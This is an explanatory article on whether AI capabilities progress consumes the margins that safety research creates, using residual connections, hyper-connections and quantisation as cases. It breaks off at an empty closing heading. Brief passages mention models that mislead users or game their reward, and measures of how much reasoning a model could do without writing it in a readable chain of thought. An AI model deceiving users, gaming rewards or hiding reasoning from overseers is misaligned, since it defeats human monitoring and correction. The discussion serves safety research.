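# Slack in AI development: whether capabilities progress uses up what safety research gains

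## The argument that capabilities work uses up safety gains

In debates about AI safety, slack is a margin that a developer has gained and not yet used. It can be a margin in the engineering, in the schedule, or in how much risk the developer will tolerate. Some people who work on AI safety argue that their own field keeps producing slack, and that AI companies soon use it to build larger and more capable systems. On that view, research that should have made AI safer mostly helps to make it more powerful. Others accept parts of this argument but think the loss is modest. Who is right affects which safety research deserves funding and whether researchers should publish it.

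These systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs a great deal of data through the network and changes the numbers a little at a time until the outputs score better, so engineers do not choose them by hand. The finished system may write working software, but the engineers who trained it cannot explain in detail how it reaches an answer.

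Safety research covers work on the problems this causes. It includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers intend, interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, and the design of tests and safeguards. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply, such as developing faster chips and better training algorithms. Plenty of work is both. For example, a coding assistant that stops deleting files its user wanted to keep has become better aligned and more useful. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes most research as dual-use in practice, affecting both capabilities and safety whichever label it carries.

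### The premises

No single author seems to have set out the whole argument in terms of slack, so the version below joins claims from several.

1. Research gives developers a better understanding of AI systems.
2. That understanding creates slack.
3. Competition and commercial incentives lead developers to spend the slack on larger or more capable systems.
4. The new systems are harder to understand than the old ones, or more dangerous.
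5. So safety ends up little better than it was before the research.

Hardly anyone disputes that safety research has to keep pace with capabilities. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that researchers might succeed at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and he compares the goal to a very precise MRI scan of a model's inner workings. Whether they succeed in time depends on how fast interpretability advances relative to capabilities. If interpretability findings also make models stronger, each success leaves researchers less time to finish.

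Understanding creates slack by reducing the need for precautions. A team that does not know why its training runs fail will use a smaller network and hold computers in reserve. Once it knows the cause, it can hold fewer in reserve and use the rest for other work. Some findings require resources instead of freeing them. If a test reveals that a model misleads its users, the developer has to spend time and money fixing the fault.

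Competition makes slack hard to keep. Suppose two companies learn to run their models in half the memory. One keeps the saving as a reserve, while the other builds a bigger model and draws customers away. The cautious company can keep its reserve only as long as somebody makes that worthwhile, perhaps customers who will pay for reliability or a regulator who insists on it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, writes that practical alignment work makes AI far more palatable to governments, and concludes that such work is accelerationist, meaning that it speeds up AI development. This can happen without any spare memory or time passing from safety to capabilities work, because the gain is in what outsiders will tolerate.

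The premise about danger can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, bigger systems are more opaque, so developers understand less of what they have built. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the wide reading. It argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, is that it would confer raw power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies. Even a perfectly obedient system could then add to the risk, because people could order it to do harm. The wide reading makes the premise much easier to defend, because it holds even if interpretability keeps pace with every new model.

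Recent evidence on whether capabilities work uses up safety gains is mixed. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI, cites results from Petri, an automated agent that audits models. By that measure, models became substantially more aligned over 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not at xAI. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also says that alignment has improved as models have grown more capable, but by too little to match the higher stakes. Its graphs are "fake" because they plot one person's intuitions, so they carry less weight than measurements would. The two accounts are compatible, but neither settles whether developers used up the safety gain, since the stakes could have risen simply because companies bought more chips.

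### Three kinds of slack

Engineering margin is spare memory, computing power or training stability. If a removal firm replaces the steel racks in its van with aluminium ones that weigh 100 kilograms less, it can either drive a lighter van, which brakes sooner, or load another 100 kilograms of furniture.

Slack is the time left over when work finishes before it has to. A student who finishes an essay two days early can use the slack to reread it or start the next one. *Slack gives you space to notice reflect on subtle things* argues for leaving such time empty, and alignment research is one of its examples. It argues that when nobody yet knows how to solve a problem, spare time and energy let people notice things they would otherwise miss without realizing it. A laboratory that fills every free month with another product launch may therefore lose some safety without noticing.

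Risk margin is the gap between the risk a system carries and the risk its developer will accept. If a parent pays for swimming lessons, the child may become safer in the shallow end than the parent requires. The parent can keep that margin or use it up by letting the child swim in deep water. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

Writers on AI training also use "slack" to mean how loosely training constrains a model, which is a separate subject. Carlsmith uses the word this way in *On "slack" in training*, and *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls it "optimization slack".

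The alignment tax links safety methods to engineering margin. It is the extra resources an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. If an aligned assistant needs 130 computers for work that an unaligned assistant does on 100, the tax is 30%. If researchers find a better method that cuts the tax to 10%, developers are more likely to use the aligned assistant, which is the point of the research. But a developer that was already using it now has 20 computers free. The third premise concerns whether those computers go into a larger model.

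The tax can also be negative, when alignment improves performance. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* mentions the alignment tax as an example of the supposed conflict between safety and capabilities, and replies that several past and current lines of research have made progress on both. Companies don't need to be persuaded to use a method with a negative tax. But the method is also a capability gain, which the company gets even if the method improves alignment less than its inventors hoped.

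### Soares and "catch-up mode"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, states the pessimistic case most clearly. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he starts from the point that engineers now build AI by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, without trying to understand the minds that result. He expects that if people could see how such a network produces its outputs, they would find a mess of coincidences and hacks.

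In his view, alignment requires untangling the mess, because nobody can aim a system they do not understand. But a tangled system is presumably also inefficient and error-prone, and sometimes defeats its own purposes. Whoever untangles it will see what the network does badly, and a repaired network will reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably. He guesses that this work will produce its first big capability gains before its first big alignment gains. Interpretability would reveal flaws in a network's architecture before it revealed that the network was pursuing the wrong ends. AI research assistants would likewise be able to help with capabilities long before they could help with alignment. So alignment stays in "catch-up mode", because whenever people try to align their AI better, someone nearby takes a few new capability insights from the work.

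Soares needs fewer premises than the five above. He argues that the same finding advances both safety and capabilities, so even a developer with no memory, time or risk tolerance to spare would benefit from it. This makes his argument harder to answer with a promise to hold slack in reserve. It also makes the argument depend heavily on the claim about order, which he offers as a prediction without citing any interpretability result that had made a model stronger. He allows an exception for an AI that is already correcting its own flaws. Researchers looking inside it might find little left to improve but still be able to see that its goals were wrong. This doesn't comfort him, because he expects such a system to be fatal anyway.

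Order matters because of what can happen in between. If capability gains arrive two years before alignment gains, and no system becomes dangerous during those two years, alignment catches up and little harm is done. If systems cross into danger during the gap, the later gain comes too late. Soares expects the second outcome, and he recommends that humanity stop and look for another route altogether, in preference to a pause that buys time for alignment research. (The recommendation also rests on a separate claim, that regulators could not tell real alignment solutions from fake ones.)

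A commenter on Soares's essay objects by citing the Wright brothers. According to the commenter, the brothers mostly worked on building better gliders, collecting their own aerodynamic data when the published figures proved wrong, and solved the control problem quickly once they had a good enough glider. This differs from the story sometimes told, in which they carefully solved steering before working on power. If AI resembles aviation, researchers can work on some alignment problems only once they have a capable system, so capabilities progress may use up some safety gains while also making further ones possible. The comparison is weakest for the failures that worry Soares most, because a glider crash killed at most the pilot and the brothers could build another glider.

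*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* takes a milder position. It mainly criticizes proposals to speed up AI skills useful to safety researchers, such as philosophical reasoning. AI systems reason badly about messy concepts and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research, so fixing them would speed up both. The post gives the example of "let's think step by step", a phrase that users added to their questions to get better answers. It looked like a harmless trick, but it helped inspire the training of reasoning models. Faster progress also leaves less time for projects unrelated to those skills, such as campaigning for a pause or building technology to verify how others use their computing power.

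Some people reply that safety researchers can hardly advance the frontier, because companies have already spent billions and made the easy improvements. The post answers that it is difficult to believe this while also believing that the proposed research is very tractable and overlaps with capabilities. That seems right, though the answer doesn't apply to research with little overlap. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* says that direct alignment work has comparatively limited capability side effects, though they vary. For example, making a model less aware that it is being tested should have few, while stopping a model from gaming its reward could make it a more useful research assistant for any purpose. A single judgment about all safety research is therefore likely to be wrong about much of it.

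### How much of the gain is lost

The offset fraction is the share of an expected safety gain that changed behaviour takes back:

offset fraction = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall expected if behaviour had not changed)

Suppose that the chance of a serious accident is 10%, and that researchers expect a new safeguard to bring it down to 5%. Developers respond by giving the system more to do, and the risk falls only to 8%. The actual fall is 2 percentage points where the researchers expected 5, so the offset fraction is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Other outcomes from the same starting point give other values:

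| Risk afterwards | Actual fall | Offset fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 0 | no loss |
| 8% | 2 points | 0.6 | partial loss |
| 10% | none | 1 | full loss |
| 12% | a rise of 2 points | 1.4 | backfire |

The fraction can even be negative, if a safeguard makes developers more careful and the risk falls further than anyone expected.

People often use a phrase like "capabilities eat the safety gains" for partial loss, full loss and backfire alike, but the three call for different responses. If the loss is partial, safety research is still worth doing, though its value is reduced. A full loss means that the research achieved nothing, at least against the risk in question. Backfire means that the world would have been safer without the research, which is a reason to keep results secret or not to seek them. Soares comes close to claiming backfire, at least while alignment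 remains unsolved, because he expects the research to make it radically easier and cheaper to destroy everything of value. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* attributes limited side effects to alignment work, which would fit a partial loss.

Even if the first four premises are all true, the loss may be only partial. Suppose the safeguard frees ten units of computing power, developers put three quarters of it into larger models, and each unit used this way adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. They add 10 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 3 points, which offsets 3 of the expected 5-point reduction, so the offset fraction is again 0.6. If they used all ten units, they would add 4 points and the offset fraction would be 0.8. Developers can therefore use all of the slack and still leave part of the safety gain intact. If they used all ten units, the safeguard would backfire only if each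 unit added more than 0.5 points.

Comparing the risk before and after the research can also mislead, because other things change in the meantime. Suppose that without the safeguard, the risk would have risen from 10% to 14% as chips became cheaper and companies built bigger systems. With the safeguard, and no change in behaviour because of it, the risk would have been 9%. The actual risk is 12%. The safeguard therefore lowered the risk by 2 points out of a possible 5, and the offset fraction is again 0.6. Comparing the 12% with the original 10% would wrongly suggest a backfire. Nobody can observe the 14% or the 9%, so any figure for the offset fraction depends on an estimate of what developers would otherwise have done.

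## How a better understanding of gradient flow led to larger networks

Much of what researchers have learned about training stability concerns gradient flow, the way the training signal passes backwards through a network. If the argument about slack is right, we would expect developers to have used the extra stability to build bigger networks, and those networks to be harder to understand.

### Why the training signal vanishes or explodes

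A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The training procedure computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. To improve the network, the procedure must also compute how the loss would change if each of its adjustable numbers rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and backpropagation computes them layer by layer, from the last to the first.

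Suppose for simplicity that each layer handles a single number. If a small change in a layer's input changes its output by 0.9 times as much, the layer has a factor of 0.9. A change at the bottom of the stack reaches the top multiplied by every factor on the way, so:

gradient at the first layer = gradient at the last layer × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor L

With 50 layers and a factor of 0.9 at each, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The first layers get half a percent of the signal and barely learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. With a factor of 1.1, the product is about 117, and the adjustments may be so large that training makes the network worse. This is the exploding gradient problem. Real layers handle thousands of numbers at once, so each factor is a matrix, but repeated multiplication causes the same problems.

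One remedy is to choose the starting weights carefully. Weights are the numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs, and engineers begin with random ones. For example, a unit might add up 100 inputs, each with variance 1 and each multiplied by an independent random weight. If the weights have variance 1/100, the sum also has variance 1, and the signal keeps its size. If they have variance 2/100, the signal's variance doubles at every layer. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) uses the term "criticality" for the state where the signal neither vanishes nor explodes exponentially with depth.

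Careful initialisation controls the signal only at the start of training, because the weights then change. Normalisation layers keep controlling it throughout training by rescaling the numbers inside the network, for example to an average of zero and a fixed spread. With both methods, engineers could begin to train networks tens of layers deep. This supports the first two premises of the argument, since researchers analysed how the signal travels and their analysis allowed engineers to add layers.

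### Residual connections

Adding more layers then caused a different problem. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The deeper network made more errors, even on the pictures it had trained on. This was odd because the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its 20 trained layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged. The training procedure failed to find any solution as good.

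Their answer was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input x to its output F(x), giving x + F(x). (In practice each connection skips two or three layers, which the notation here treats as one.) To pass its input on unchanged, a layer now only has to push F towards zero. Each layer's factor in the product above becomes 1 + F′(x), so the signal gets past a layer even when F′ is close to zero. If F′ is 0.01 at each of 50 layers, a plain network multiplies the signal by 0.01⁵⁰, which is practically zero, while a residual network multiplies it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. Residual connections don't guarantee stability, though. If F′ is 0.1 at every layer, the factor is 1.1 and the signal again grows 117 times.

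On ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, He and colleagues recorded how often each network's first guess was wrong:

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" found that adding layers made a plain network less accurate but a residual network more accurate. A residual network with 152 layers did better still.

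Later accounts, such as *mHC-lite* (2026), often credit the residual connection with curing vanishing gradients. Kaiming He and his colleagues, who introduced it, thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the trouble, because their plain networks already had normalisation layers and the gradients were healthy when they checked. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for future study. The first premise therefore fits this case less well than it fits initialisation. The slack came from a puzzling experiment and a simple idea, so keeping a theory of gradient flow secret might not have delayed it at all.

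Engineers used the new stability to add depth. The 152-layer network was eight times as deep as the VGG networks that had done well the year before. Measured by the operations needed to process a picture, it was smaller than the 19-layer VGG network (11.3 billion against 19.6 billion) but larger than its own 34-layer relative (3.6 billion). Some of the stability was of no use. A residual network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty, but it misclassified 7.93% of new CIFAR-10 pictures, against 6.43% for one with 110 layers. The team blamed overfitting, meaning that the network had fitted its training pictures too closely. Engineers have no reason to build a bigger network that works less well, so they don't automatically use up every margin they have.

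### From stable training to larger language models

Most current language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. This keeps training stable but creates a weakness. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the total grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks.

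In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the benefit of adding layers. They trained networks with about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), ranging from shallow and wide to deep and narrow. In the standard design, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. Engineers could train the deeper network without trouble, but its higher loss gave them no reason to use it.

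Hyper-connections are meant to make depth useful again by keeping several residual streams and letting each layer mix them. The 1 in the derivative then becomes a matrix that the network learns, and the signal passes through a product of such matrices, so it can again grow or shrink out of control. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams and saw the loss suddenly jump after about 12,000 steps. They calculated that the product of the matrices could amplify a signal by a factor that peaked at about 3,000, when ideally it would be 1.

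Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, allows only matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column sums to 1. If two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 70% of its own value and takes 30% of the other's, they become 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. If each kept 80% and took 30%, the total would grow by a tenth at every layer, which over 50 layers is the factor of 117 again. Multiplying two of the permitted matrices gives another permitted matrix, so the total stays the same over any number of layers. The software only approximates the constraint, by rescaling rows and columns in turn 20 times, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) warns that the errors can accumulate across layers. They stayed small in the 27-billion-parameter model, where the peak amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. The whole design added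 6.7% to training time.

Of the recent cases, this one fits the argument best, because the analysis pointed directly to the fix. But the experiments, at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, compare models of equal size, so they measure a gain in quality. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model scored 43.8, the unconstrained version 48.9 and the constrained version 51.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several streams, which the unconstrained version also had, though it was unstable. The constraint matters more for what it lets developers try next than for its effect on the score.

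DeepSeek (2026) then used the method to build a larger model and a cheaper one. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 2.4 times as many as the company's earlier V3.2. V4-Flash has 284 billion, fewer than half as many as V3.2, but beats it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reports. DeepSeek also changed its training data, attention layers and optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), so we can't tell from the comparison how much of either result is due to stable residual streams.

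Even with the constraint, training at this scale was unstable. DeepSeek traced the instability to extreme values in the layers that send each word to a few of many specialised sub-networks. It found two fixes, choosing the sub-networks using slightly older weights and capping the extreme values, but writes that a full theoretical explanation of both remains an open question. Developers can evidently gain stability by trial and error, which weakens the idea that safety researchers could slow them down by withholding explanations.

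Little of the growth has come from adding layers. V4-Pro has 61 layers, fewer than half as many as the image network of 2015, although each contains both an attention and a feed-forward part. Adding layers takes more computation and memory even when the number of parameters stays the same. When Wang and colleagues went from 16 layers to 70, the computation needed to read a text rose by almost half, and the memory needed to keep track of it more than doubled.

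The stabilising constraint may reduce the benefit of depth. In the same tests, unconstrained hyper-connections kept improving up to 70 layers, while the constrained version did best at 24. Repeated averaging is a likely cause. The two streams in the example above go from 10 and 2 to 7.6 and 4.4, then to about 6.6 and 5.4. After a few more layers they are almost identical, so having two of them adds little. Loosening the constraint to get more from depth means giving up some stability, and one unconstrained network with 500 million parameters had exploding gradients.

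A similar trade-off appears with attention residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier outputs. The full version also kept improving up to 70 layers, while a version that saves memory by grouping layers into blocks did best at 20 layers. Wang and colleagues ran the block version with the same number of block boundaries as Kimi K3, a large commercial model whose developers apparently preferred to save memory.

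Gated attention is a case where stability bought better results at the same size. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each attention layer by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input, so that it can turn parts of the output down. They tested this on a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, and narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the total size equal. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.008 the ordinary model failed to train, while the gated model trained normally:

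| Model | Learning rate | Perplexity (lower is better) | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 32.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.008 | training failed | – |
| Gated | 0.0053 | 7.101 | 36.7% |
| Gated | 0.008 | 7.078 | 39.7% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Nearly all of the drop in perplexity came from adding the gate at the old learning rate. The faster rate, which only the stable model could use, reduced perplexity very little further but helped more with the maths problems. Qiu and colleagues found the design by comparing more than 30 variants, not by deriving it from a theory of gradients. They attribute its success mainly to the extra flexibility the gate provides and to how much output it shuts off.

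### Whether the new networks are harder to understand

None of these researchers set out to make AI safer, so there is no expected safety gain to calculate an offset fraction from. The same objection applies to savings from quantisation. We can still check the fourth premise, that the networks this new stability made possible are harder to understand.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, known as the chain of thought, but they can't easily read the computation that produces each word of it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest sequence of computing steps that never passes through readable text. The longer the sequence, the more reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much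 of this unwritten reasoning is possible, and the length of the sequence is a more useful one. Every additional layer lengthens the sequence.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so the limit grew only 2.6 times as the model grew about 27 times larger. They also found that models with many specialised sub-networks, like DeepSeek's, probably have a lower serial depth than models that use all their parameters for every word. A developer that uses more stable training to add sub-networks therefore adds less room for hidden reasoning than one that uses it to add layers.

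Measurements across models support this. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure and finds that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who says the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023. This is a company's claim about its own products, but it is consistent with the models whose designs are public. By this measure, better gradient flow has made networks only slightly more opaque. But the measure covers only how much silent reasoning a network has room for, and a network could become harder to interpret in other ways.

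Opaque depth could increase quickly if developers turn to designs that reason without words. Sheffield and colleagues expect that the increase could be large. When an ordinary language model picks a word, the choice blocks the gradient, so backpropagation can't reshape the written words into a private code. Some newer designs feed the network's internal numbers back into it instead. Training them can mean sending gradients through a much longer chain of steps, which is the problem that work on gradient flow addresses. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), for example, uses normalisation and scaled residual connections to stabilise networks that run the same layers repeatedly. Each extra pass adds computation that nobody can read, without adding parameters.

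Some evidence also comes from networks of equal size. Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contribution of each later layer. In the last three quarters of 32-layer networks, they found a strong effect in about 1% of layer pairs with the standard design, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. They also decoded each layer's output into a prediction of the next word. These predictions moved steadily towards the final answer in the standard network, but much less steadily with attention residuals.

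Strong dependence between layers makes a network harder to understand one layer at a time, and so do intermediate predictions that fluctuate from layer to layer. But the layers in the newer designs also have more distinct functions, and a layer with a distinct function may be easier to describe than one of twenty that all make similar small corrections. The experiments tested how well networks use depth, so they don't show which effect is larger.

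Gated attention may also help researchers who use attention patterns to see which words a model is drawing on. In the ordinary model, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first word of the text, whatever that word was and however little it had to do with the answer. With the gate, the figure fell to 4.8%. Qiu and colleagues link this change to better performance on long texts.

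## How quantisation savings are spent

Stable training lets developers attempt a larger network, but they still have to pay for its memory and computation. Quantisation lowers that cost by using fewer bits to store or compute the network's numbers. Engineers can calculate exactly how much memory it frees, so this kind of slack is easier to track than most.

### How rounding saves memory

Take four weights: 0.52, −1.40, 0.07 and 0.94. Each normally occupies 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Quantising the list takes four steps:

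1. Choose a scale. The largest weight, ignoring its sign, is 1.40, and 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.2, so each whole number stands for a step of 0.2.
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round. The results 2.6, −7, 0.35 and 4.7 become 3, −7, 0 and 5.
3. Store these whole numbers, along with the scale.
4. Multiply by the scale when the network needs the weights. They come back as 0.6, −1.4, 0 and 1.0.

The largest error is 0.08. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so no error in this list could exceed 0.006.

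A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also has to store scales, each shared by many parameters. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 4-bit format from the chip company NVIDIA in which every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per parameter, or about 39 GB.

A developer that owns 140 GB of memory could now fill it with a model of 280 billion parameters. It could also run four copies of the old model to serve more users. It could let the model reason at greater length, since the record of a long text also takes up memory. It could give up three quarters of the hardware to save money, or use the spare memory for safety tests and interpretability experiments.

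Some researchers have used the savings to study models that would otherwise be too large for their hardware. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because memory was limited. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which would take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits. Without quantisation, few people outside the large companies could examine a model of that size.

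DeepSeek used much of its own saving to handle longer texts. Its V4 models store their specialised sub-networks in 4 bits and compress their record of the text processed so far. For a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory V3.2 needed for this record. DeepSeek says this makes longer tasks and longer reasoning feasible. The 4-bit weights save memory but don't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

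### The outliers that broke 8-bit models

The simple scheme fails if one number is much larger than the rest. Adding a fifth number, 14, to the list above raises the scale from 0.2 to 2. The five numbers then come back as 0, −2, 0, 0 and 14, with three of the original four rounded to zero.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that this happens inside large language models. They compared ordinary 8-bit quantisation with a method of their own, measuring perplexity:

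| Parameters | Full precision | Ordinary 8-bit | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

With ordinary quantisation, the largest model did worse than one a fifth of its size. Researchers looked for the cause in the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Each layer handles a long list of these for every token, and a few positions in the list held values up to 20 times larger than the others. When a model with 6.7 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens, about 150,000 such outliers appeared, all in the same six positions.

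Dettmers and colleagues then set the outlier positions to zero, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. When they did the same to an equal number of random positions, it rose by about 0.1%. Deleting the outliers or rounding them carelessly would therefore damage the model, so the researchers multiplied the outlier positions at 16 bits and everything else, more than 99.9% of the values, at 8 bits. This still cut the memory for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, almost in half.

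The case fits the first two premises of the argument about slack better than residual connections do, because the explanation came first and led directly to the saving. It is less clear that the saving went into larger models. The method raised the largest model that a university server with eight 24 GB graphics cards could run from 66 billion parameters to 175 billion. But a company server with eight 80 GB cards could already run the 175-billion-parameter model without the method, and that was about the largest model anyone had published. Dettmers and colleagues expected their method to give poorly equipped researchers access to large models and to let rich organisations serve more models on the same chips, neither of which requires training a larger model.

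### Training with 8 and 4 bits

LLM.int8() shrinks a model after training. Using fewer bits during training is harder, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Gradient values too small for the format also become zero, so the corresponding weights stop learning from them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that 4-bit training of a smaller NVIDIA model produced roughly three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit training.

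The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first successful use of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at the rental price it assumed. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, reports that the error relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25% in tests on two smaller models. NVIDIA's software had supported 8-bit training for some time by then, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says that no large open-source model had used it. Engineers had to do a good deal of work before the savings could be used.

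NVIDIA moved on to 4 bits in 2025, training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Three of its techniques deal with the problems above:

- Random Hadamard transforms spread an outlier over its neighbours. In the smallest case, the pair 8 and 0 becomes (8 + 0)/√2 and (8 − 0)/√2, or 5.7 and 5.7, which a shared scale can handle. Applying the same operation again restores 8 and 0.
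- Stochastic rounding keeps small gradients alive on average. If the nearest available values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding always turns 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five, so the average is still 0.1.
- About 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, stays at higher precision. Training failed when NVIDIA put every linear layer (one that multiplies its input by a table of weights) into 4 bits.

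The 12-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as an 8-bit version of itself on a broad knowledge test (62.58% against 62.62%), but lower on coding (56.7% against 59.5%). NVIDIA suspected that noise in the tests explained some of the coding gap.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved the method and tested it on two further models. Meanwhile *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 4-bit training run at far larger scale. The table gives the extra loss that each model suffered from 4-bit training:

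| Model | Training tokens | Extra loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | below 1%, then just above 1.5% at the end | 8 bits |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | below 1.2% | 16 bits |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | below 0.81% | 16 bits |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 trillion | below 0.4% on average | 16 bits |

The last figure comes from a different kind of test. Training the whole model twice would have taken too much compute, so NVIDIA switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits and continued training them for 74 billion tokens. This may understate the gain from a full 16-bit run. Still, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also found a smaller gap in a larger model when comparing full runs of the same length.

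Failures can take a long time to appear. When Agrusa and colleagues put all the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training went wrong only after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker methods often looked better than stronger ones early on. A developer therefore has to use a lot of computation to find out whether a saving is real.

Quantisation can save much less time than the chips' speed suggests. NVIDIA's chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit numbers, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, reports an overall speed gain of only about 20%. Making 22% of the running time four times as fast would have the same effect. Training also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so its memory needs don't fall by three quarters.

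### How far precision can fall

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to work out what developers should do with lower precision. They trained 465 small models at different precisions and fitted a formula to the results. It treats a model with N parameters at P bits as if it were a smaller model at full precision:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The bracket is cubed because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the attention calculation. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the amount of text and the number of bits, so halving the bits lets a developer train twice as many parameters on the same text with the same compute.

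Suppose γ is 4, a value chosen here because it puts the best precision close to the one Kumar and colleagues found. A developer that could afford 100 billion parameters at 16 bits would have these choices for the same money:

| Bits | Parameters | Effective share | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 billion | 95% | 95 billion |
| 8 | 200 billion | 65% | 129 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 25% | 101 billion |
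| 2 | 800 billion | 6% | 49 billion |

The best choice is a model twice as large at 8 bits, so a developer with a fixed budget that wants the best model will put the saving into more parameters. The third premise of the argument therefore holds here even without a race between companies.

The formula also implies a limit to the saving. Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, and warned that going below 4 would force developers to make models more than four times as large to maintain performance. However, their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they used none of the NVIDIA techniques that have since made 4-bit training work much better than the table suggests. They also found that the best precision does not generally depend on the computing budget, while *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that it rises with the budget.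 If it does rise, the biggest developers have the least to gain from using fewer bits.

Quantisation can save only so much in any case. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that weights cannot usefully go below 1.58 bits each, which is the information in a choice between three values. Going from 16 bits to 1.58 would make the weights about ten times smaller, but a developer could do this only once, so it could not sustain many years of growth.

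Quantising a model after training has another limit. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on more text loses more performance when quantised, perhaps because each weight holds more information. Past a certain point, additional training makes the quantised model worse.

### Where the savings went

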